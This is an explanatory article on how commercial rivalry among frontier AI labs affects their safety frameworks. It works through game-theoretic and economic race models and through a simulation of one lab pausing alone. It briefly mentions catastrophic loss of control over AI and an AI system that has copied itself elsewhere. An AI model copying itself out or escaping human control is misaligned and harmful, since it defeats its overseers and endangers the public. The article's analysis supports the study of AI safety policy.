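# Competition, Commercial Revenue and Safety Standards at Frontier AI Companies

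## What are AI safety commitments, and what would a race to the bottom be?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence about the precautions they will take before they train, use or release a dangerous model. Many of these promises are voluntary. A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standards because rivals have lowered theirs or may do so, until all are worse off in their own judgment. Outside critics and several of the companies fear that commercial rivalry will weaken safety commitments in this way. Some of the same companies also believe they must keep competing, because a company that drops out can no longer do the research that makes AI safer.

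### The companies and their income

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers those three along with Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Not all nine are at the frontier at any given time.

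Labs earn money mainly by selling subscriptions to chatbots and by charging businesses and programmers for each unit of text that a model reads or writes. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors, and Anthropic now has shares on the stock exchange, according to HuffPost Greece in *Anthropic*. A lab pays for a long training run months before it has anything to sell, so a precaution that delays the run or the release also delays income. A precaution that limits who can buy the model reduces income. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports.

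### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. The companies had promised to do so in the Seoul commitments of 2024, which call on them to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they mitigate it. Legislation in California and the European Union also increasingly requires such policies.

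The core of a framework is what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment, under which a lab responds in a specified way if a model reaches a predefined capability. The "if" half is a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds at two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas, one of which is cyberattack. A model reaches High in cyberattack when, for example, it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the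 safeguards suffice, but management makes the final decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model that the company places at the Critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's thresholds in a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also thinks every developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

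Labs word their safety commitments differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of the three leading labs. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause, so the same model can cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 had no cyberattack threshold, although the company continued to test for the capability.

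Some companies have policies for halting work on a model that crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. According to Anterola and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR compared twelve published policies and found that nine contain conditions for halting a model's release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Some of these conditions depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations. The first is that it has a clear lead over every competitor, though the promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards,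 whatever its competitors did.

### The race to the bottom as a game

Economists and lawyers long used "race to the bottom" mainly to describe competition between governments. When a state cuts taxes or loosens its rules to attract firms, its neighbours face pressure to do the same, and in the end no state has gained firms and all have lost revenue or protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies the idea to AI companies. If one company shortens its safety tests to release sooner, it gains ground on its rivals, and they shorten their own tests to catch up. The companies end up in much the same relative positions, but each invests less in safety than it would prefer.

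An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Labs A and B compete for customers worth 8 points in total, and each chooses between full and reduced precautions. If they make the same choice, they split the customers and earn 4 points each. If only one lab reduces its precautions, it releases first and earns 7 points, leaving 1 for the other. Each lab that reduces its precautions also imposes an expected loss of 2 points on itself and 2 on its rival, because a serious accident at either lab would hurt both.

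| | B takes full precautions | B cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes full precautions** | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B 5 |
| **A cuts precautions** | A 5, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 points by being careful too and 5 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets −1 by staying careful and 0 by cutting. A therefore does one point better by cutting whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both labs cut and end with 0, though both would have had 4 if they had stayed careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the danger to itself, as long as each ignores the 2 points the other loses when it cuts. The table does not include losses to the public, so the true result of mutual cutting would be worse than 0.

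One payoff changes if customers distrust a lab that cuts corners when they can buy from a careful rival instead. This distrust might lower the payoff for being the only lab to cut corners from, say, 5 points to 3.

| | B takes full precautions | B cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes full precautions** | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B 3 |
| **A cuts precautions** | A 3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If A expects B to be careful, A does better by being careful too, scoring 4 points rather than 3. If A expects B to cut safety, A does better by cutting it too, scoring 0 rather than −1. Either pattern, both careful or both cutting safety, can therefore last. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

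Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Taking full precautions then earns A an average of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1 points. In the second game, cutting precautions earns an average of 3*p*, so A does better by being careful whenever *p* is greater than one half. In the first game, cutting them earns 5*p*, which is more than 5*p* − 1 at every value of *p*. Reassurance about B can therefore lead A to be careful in the second game, but in a single round of the first game only a change in the payoffs would do so.

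It is unclear which game the labs are in, and their statements fit both. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a researcher who left OpenAI with the warning that, however responsible one lab may be, "others can still cut corners to catch up". The researcher's fear is that the careful lab will get −1, the worst outcome in either table. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures, if all of them have strong ones, is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But it depends on knowing what the competitors do, and the frameworks give little help in estimating *p* from the example. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can claim commitments similar to its rivals' while justifying almost any release schedule.

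### The floor

A lab's safety floor is the minimum precaution it will accept when training, using or releasing a model. Each stage has its own dangers, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate measures for research, internal use and public release. The industry floor is the lowest safety floor among frontier labs.

A company's safety floor is the standard it would still meet when its safeguards are late and a rival is about to launch. A framework is evidence of that floor, but sometimes weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release, which leaves the thresholds without effect. A company may also behave far better than its floor most of the time. Anthropic, for example, says it would strongly consider a pause even in situations where its policy does not require one. The closest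 thing to a written floor in Anthropic's policy is the list of measures it expects to carry out regardless of what any other company does. Anthropic keeps that list separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

In public debate, people often mistake two other quantities for the floor. One is the amount of safety research, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause serious harm, which can be measured in staff, money or computing power. The other is the speed of development, or how fast a lab makes its models more capable.

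A hypothetical lab has 100 safety researchers and releases a model only after outside testers have tried for four weeks, and failed, to get instructions for a weapon out of it. A year later the lab has 200 safety researchers, but a competitor is about to launch, so it accepts one week of the same test. The lab has doubled its safety research staff and lowered its minimum safety standard, and a press release could truthfully mention only the larger staff. If the new researchers had invented a test that finds in one week what used to take four, the standard would not have dropped, because it depends on how much protection the test provides, not how long it takes.

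Speed can change while the other two stay the same. If the lab keeps its four-week test and its 100 researchers but releases a much stronger model every three months instead of every year, it has broken no promise, but its researchers have a quarter of the time to understand each model before the next one arrives. In a roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic has begun to treat the pace of research as a policy question distinct from the safeguards on particular models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

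In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to both its research and its written standard. It said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The additional computing power does not show whether the new framework will be stricter than the old one.

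### Whose bottom?

Labs do not all change their safety standards in the same direction. If strictness is scored from 0 to 10, the strictest lab might loosen its minimum standard from 8 to 6 while the weakest tightens its own from 3 to 4. The average of the two would fall from 5.5 to 5, but the lowest minimum in the industry would rise from 3 to 4. Observers could describe these same changes as a race to the bottom or as progress, so a claim that standards are falling should specify which lab and which standard.

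The Future of Life Institute's grades partly reflect this mixed movement. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the summer of 2026, a C+, unchanged from the previous winter, even though the institute lists it among the labs that weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Meta is also on that list, but it rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework. A panel of seven reviewers based the grades on 37 indicators, ranging from user privacy to the treatment of whistleblowers, so the grades can't stand in for safety floors, and a company's grade can improve even if its floor drops.

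The industry floor can also drop without any lab changing its safety practices. According to the institute, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks. If one of them caught up with the strongest models while keeping its present practices, and those practices were looser than any existing frontier lab's, the industry floor would fall even though no company had broken or weakened a commitment.

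## Why would rival companies take more risk than any of them wants?

The simple prisoner's dilemma gives each lab only two choices, with fixed payoffs. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of an AI race, in which a lab can trade any amount of safety for speed. The outcome in these models depends on how far apart the labs are in the race, how many there are and how much money each has. Each lab also chooses its plan at the start and cannot later reward or punish a rival.

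### The leader and the follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

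A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to lose its customers to the winner has high enmity even if it does not hate its rivals, and so does a company that trusts nobody else with the technology.

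Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the probability that its own AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent between the two when

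*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the gap divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. This is the most careful it can be without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and being less careful would add risk without any benefit.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, but that would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, overtaking would be worth 0.5 to the follower and staying behind only 0.4, so the follower would overtake.

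Both teams would prefer a safer race. If they both took complete precautions at an enmity of 0.5, the leader would still win, but it would get 1 instead of 0.6, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. If only the leader took complete precautions, the follower would overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.7. The follower never wins the race in this model, but its ability to win creates a 40% chance of disaster.

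### What the teams know, and how many there are

Real labs have only a rough idea of the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared three situations, in which each team knows no team's capability (not even its own), only its own, or every team's. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, the outcome depends mainly on skill, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, skimping determines who wins, and the teams take no precautions at all.

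If nobody knows anything, each team chooses its safety level by weighing two effects. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, and with *n* teams its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill each make the race more dangerous.

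With an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas for the three situations give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone knows all of them** | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how strong any team is, including their own. When they know every team's strength, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. When they know only their own, the weaker teams take the risks, and disaster becomes likely only if every team is weak. Knowing every team's strength is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but the opposite can be true if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

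That finding is a weak basis for advising labs to hide their progress. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later analysis of the same three situations, finds that labs compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. It also concludes that races are usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

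Adding teams always increases the danger in two of Armstrong and colleagues' three situations. In the third, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when it has more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, the probability of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

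### When more money makes the race safer, and when it does not

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *s* is the level of precaution at which a team will go ahead, which is close to the idea of a safety floor. The teams have no budgets, so the model doesn't cover how much a lab spends on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how competition affects that spending. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives.

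They find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A simple model of such a race, with invented numbers, has the same pattern. Suppose the arrival rate of AGI depends on total spending on speed, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of that spending. The probability of catastrophe is the fraction of the winner's budget that went to speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe is a loss of 1 for every firm. Firms discount the future, so they prefer gains sooner and losses later, and one unit of spending on speed gives an arrival rate equal to their discount rate.

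A single firm with a budget of 10 spends about 14% of it on speed. If two firms split the same budget equally, each spends 22% of its share on speed, and with five firms each spends 27%. The single firm hurries only to get the benefits earlier. A firm with rivals also hurries to improve its chance of winning, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole because it lowers the rivals' chances.

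As the number of firms grows, the race can reach a point where each firm would be better off if AGI never came. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this point the critical market size. In the example with five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 73% chance that the win is safe, which together add about 0.145 to its expected payoff. The 27% chance of catastrophe subtracts about 0.273. Each firm therefore expects to lose 0.128 when AGI arrives, but it still races because dropping out would only lower the risk of catastrophe to about 26% and would leave it no chance of winning. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

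The critical size also determines what happens when every firm has more money. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical size. With few firms, more money makes AGI safer when it comes. With many firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. In the invented race the critical size is three firms, and a tenfold increase in every firm's budget changes the share spent on speed, and so the probability of catastrophe, as follows:

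| Number of firms | Budget of 1 each | Budget of 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 24% | 21% |
| Three | 25% | 25% |
| Five | 27% | 28% |

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it soon, so part of what it spends on speed is simply to make AGI arrive earlier. When both firms become richer, AGI arrives sooner anyway. Extra speed is then worth less, and each firm can afford to put a larger share of its spending into making AGI safe.

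With five firms, each expects to lose from AGI and would like it to come later, so each spends a little less on speed to delay it. When all five become richer, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does. Holding back then delays it very little, so each firm spends a larger share of its budget on trying to win. With three firms, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so no firm cares when AGI arrives and extra money doesn't change how they divide their budgets.

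Revenue is one source of a lab's resources, so this result bears on the claim that revenue makes labs safer. Giving every lab an extra billion dollars could reduce risk in an industry of two labs and increase it in an industry of five. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the firms. If the harm to each firm were 3 instead of 1 in the example, the critical size would fall to between two and three. The changes in the table are also small compared with the tenfold increase in money that produces them. The firms in the example receive their budgets whatever they do, but a real lab has to sell something to earn revenue, which gives it another reason to release early.

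*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an enormous danger does not deter a firm from deploying if a catastrophe would hurt it equally whether it or a rival caused it. The expected loss is then the same whenever the firm deploys, so it does not affect the decision. The argument weakens if a firm's own precautions change the odds of a catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger does restrain the firm that is behind, which will not overtake the leader if it would have to give up too much safety.

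A firm that stands to lose by racing has good reason to want a rule that slows everyone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita has suggested that this may explain why companies call for regulation while investing billions. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported one such appeal in September 2026. Such an appeal does not prove this motive, since a leading lab might also welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead.

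### Whose costs, and whose subsidy

A government could change the labs' resources by making computing power more expensive or by paying a lab to be safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies both policies in a model where competing labs use computing power to produce performance and safety. If the labs are equally matched, raising the price of computing power reduces the danger if and only if performance grows faster than safety as computing power increases, because a lab that buys fewer chips then gives up more performance than safety. If safety grows faster, raising the price increases the danger.

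A large enough subsidy to a single lab can push the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. When labs differ in how efficiently they use resources, the more productive one is often the better one to subsidize. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more careful lab, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, is typically the better choice only if that lab is much more careful than its competitors. A subsidy to a lab that is only somewhat more careful often makes the world less safe.

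Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests one way that subsidizing a careful lab could reduce safety. If the careful lab trails the leader by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. A subsidy that brings the careful lab level with the leader reduces both labs' safety to zero. A much larger subsidy that puts the careful lab 0.5 ahead would allow it to take complete precautions. Jensen and colleagues' model is different, but in both models, funding the better-intentioned competitor does not necessarily help.

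### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Rivalry can either hasten or delay a product's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a finished product which might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it privately for one period and then decide. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

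Suppose the market is worth 100 in each of two periods and both products are built in the same way, so they are either both unsafe (a 10% chance) or both safe. An unsafe release costs 940, and private testing always finds the fault. Releasing early brings expected revenue of 90 and an expected loss of 94 in the first period, a net loss of 4, so the firms have a higher combined payoff if both wait. Each then expects 45 from its half of the later market. If both release early, they split the loss of 4 and each expects 43 overall.

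If a firm that releases alone keeps 55% of the later market, it expects to lose 4 at first and earn 49.5 later.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 45, B 45 | A 40.5, B 45.5 |
| **A releases early** | A 45.5, B 40.5 | A 43, B 43 |

A head start of only five percentage points is enough to create this prisoner's dilemma. If the first firm kept 53% instead, a firm would earn 43.7 by releasing alone and 42.3 by waiting alone. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute premature release in this second case to the fear of missing out. They also find that similar products make a race more likely when testing is perfect, because the firms are more likely to share the later market, which is when a head start is an advantage.

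Poor private testing combined with similar products can instead make firms wait too long, because a rival's release then reveals more than a firm's own tests. Each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its mistakes. Sometimes only one firm releases and sometimes neither does, even though their combined profits would be higher if both did. Choi and colleagues find that firms release too early when the probability that a product is unsafe is low, wait too long when it is moderate, and do not release early at all once it is high enough.

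"Too much" here means too much for the firms' profits. If the harm to society is large, the public usually does best when neither firm releases early, so a delay that costs the companies money can still be good for everyone else. Competition can also make a well-designed penalty fail. A monopolist chooses the release date that is best for society if its liability equals *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* the benefit to consumers, both as multiples of the firm's profit. With a second firm in the market, both can still release too soon under the same rule.

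Learning from a rival's mistakes also requires surviving them. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would not hold for a system that had already copied itself elsewhere or helped someone release a pathogen.

### Which assumptions fit real labs?

A strong race needs a large prize for being first. Armstrong and colleagues model a winner-takes-all contest, which describes today's market poorly because several labs sell similar products at once. Choi and colleagues list more modest advantages, such as data from early users, help from a lab's own AI in building the next version, and customers who dislike switching, though they acknowledge research suggesting that the data advantage can fade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated.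 But labs act on the prize they expect, so they can race just as hard for a huge prize that doesn't exist. The prize is also only part of the incentive, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates it from the harm that a lab's speed imposes on others.

Most of these models also assume that safety takes resources away from performance, which is doubtful for everyday failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety work is hard to separate from product improvements, and that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident. Customers have good reason to avoid a model that deletes their files, for example. But the article also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The assumed trade-off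 between safety and performance is therefore most plausible for catastrophic harms, which safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

The simplest models also make the doubtful assumption that all labs agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, so the labs all understand the danger of racing. Real labs disagree about both. A lab that thinks the risk is tiny will cut safety more than the formulas imply and will not regard the result as a mistake. A lab that thinks its rivals are much more dangerous than itself may believe that racing reduces the total risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model uses a single number for enmity, which would represent this belief and a wish for market share in the same way.

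Racing also may not be the best reply to everything a rival might do. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the contest, partly because one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. This objection would not apply if each side chose only once, without seeing the other's choice. But a single choice is the hardest of the game's assumptions to defend for companies that release new models several times a year and watch each other's announcements closely.

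## What does one company achieve by slowing down alone?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company leads. An article in Lawfare agrees that a pause by one lab would accomplish little. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*, Anthropic's policy document goes further and warns that the world could end up less safe if the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

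In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper of November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tests what a lab can achieve by slowing down alone. The paper adds rivals to the single-lab model from Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each develop their own AI systems with their own computing power, which doubles every six months. Each lab chooses what share of that power to spend on capability research, which makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. At full speed, a lab spends half its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the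 probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is 75%.

Delay gives safety research more time to progress before each stronger AI system arrives. In the model, a year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also increases the danger by adding months with AI systems that are already dangerous.

The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. If *V* is 8.3% a month and every lab takes one more month, *H* falls by 0.083 and the probability drops from 75% to about 73%.

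If labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative and waiting would only prolong the exposure. With Gan's baseline numbers, *V* is positive, and it is larger when labs are moving faster. Labs therefore slow down until *V* falls to what Gan calls the hurdle, the level at which another month of waiting no longer seems worth it to them.

### The hurdle for a racing lab

Suppose *N* identical labs are level with each other and one considers arriving a month later. Its delay would make only its own models safer, so the industry's total hazard would fall by *V*/*N*. That reduction would also protect its rivals, but the lab does not count the benefit to them.

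Against this, the lab has to wait a month longer for its payoff. That costs it the monthly discount rate, *r*, which is 0.25%.

Slowing down also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which here means commercial leadership. Only one lab wins it, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds by an amount that depends on the contest sensitivity, κ. At the baseline value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. If three labs are level and one falls a month behind, its chance of winning drops by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points.

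To compare that loss with the others, let *B* be what a lab is worth at the end even if it does not win. The winner also gets a prize, which the baseline sets at 3*B*, so a lab with a one-third chance of winning has a total stake of 2*B*. Lowering that chance by 1.7 percentage points costs the lab 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of its stake. In general, the loss as a share of the stake is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's final value. Here π is 3*B* out of 6*B*, or 0.5.

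The lab accepts the delay if the reduction in hazard is at least as large as the two costs:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three labs, this comes to 3 × 0.25% plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%, which is about 8.3% a month. Of the 0.75%, 0.25% is the ordinary loss from waiting and 0.5% is due to the hazard externality, the danger that one lab's speed creates for others. The remaining 7.5% is due to the prize.

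A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab at once, changes this calculation. All the labs arrive a month later, so the full *V* counts and every lab keeps the same chance of winning. The only remaining downside is the wait, and the labs as a group gain from another month whenever *V* is at least *r*. The minimum *V* that justifies another month falls from 8.3% for a racing lab to 0.25% under the common rule.

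### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan compares the race with a case in which all the labs follow the rule that maximizes their combined payoff. Even though this rule ignores losses to the public, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. Two other cases each remove one cause of the race.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
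| **Labs race** | 50% | 75% |
| **Labs race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds** | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 6% |

The research shares are tiny because computing power grows so quickly that modest reductions barely delay arrival. A lab that halves its share from 50% to 25% arrives only about four months later. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the labs' best choice would be a research share of 7.7%, with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

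The race adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Taking away the prize for speed removes 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the labs first count all the hazard they create, the risk falls to 33%, and taking away the prize then accounts for only 39% of the original difference. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the harm is three times as willing to take risks for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

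Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed catastrophe probability of 25%.

| Full-speed probability of catastrophe | Prize's share of the difference, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

On average, the prize accounts for most of the difference in the more dangerous scenario, and the hazard externality accounts for most of it in the less dangerous one.

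Gan assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then chose κ to produce this behaviour, so none of this measures how much real labs care about winning. The prize has to account for whatever part of the behaviour is not explained by waiting costs and the hazard externality. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as rivalry between countries or a belief that the danger is small, the calculation includes that in the prize too.

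### One lab slows down

Gan tests unilateral restraint by holding one lab at the common rule's research share of 0.06% for the whole takeoff period and letting the other two respond. They cut their own shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from holding all three labs to the same limit. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

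Most of the benefit comes directly from the lab that slows. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe under Gan's formulas would still be about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. The rivals slow a little because each now has an almost even chance of winning the prize, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe.

By the same formulas, the lab that slows loses about a fifth of its expected payoff compared with the race, while each rival's more than doubles, since the rivals are safer and have one fewer serious competitor. A common rule would more than triple the payoff of all three. In this model, a lone pause helps everyone except the lab that pauses. That is a good reason for a company not to pause alone, but it contradicts the claim that doing so would help nobody.

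Anthropic's stronger warning, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, cannot come true under these assumptions. Even if both rivals responded by putting 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, the risk would be about 68%, still lower than in the original race. But the model leaves out several things the warning depends on: some labs may be more careful than others, one lab's safety research may also protect other labs' models, and rivals may gain staff or chips from the lab that slows.

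The result depends heavily on the first of these assumptions. If an unusually careful lab accounted for a tenth of the total hazard instead of a third, and its rivals did not react, the same restraint would reduce the risk only from 75% to about 71%. If that lab's research had also been making its rivals' models safer, losing that research could outweigh the benefit. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a lab that is much safer than its competitors and shares what it learns.

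A lone pause might also persuade other companies and politicians to act. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post of June 2026, imagines the company stopping capability research for three months, putting all its resources into safety, and letting outsiders verify it. The post predicts that this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did, and would alarm politicians. As a precedent, it cites Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model immediately, after which the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute. One commenter replies that a lone pause could happen only once and would have very little chance of leading to a global one. Gan's model leaves out governments and public opinion, so it cannot settle this disagreement, and a single call for an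 institute is weak evidence that other labs would stop.

### How far to trust the numbers

The paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and took responsibility for checking the output. The paper's inputs are a bigger source of doubt. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered those figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

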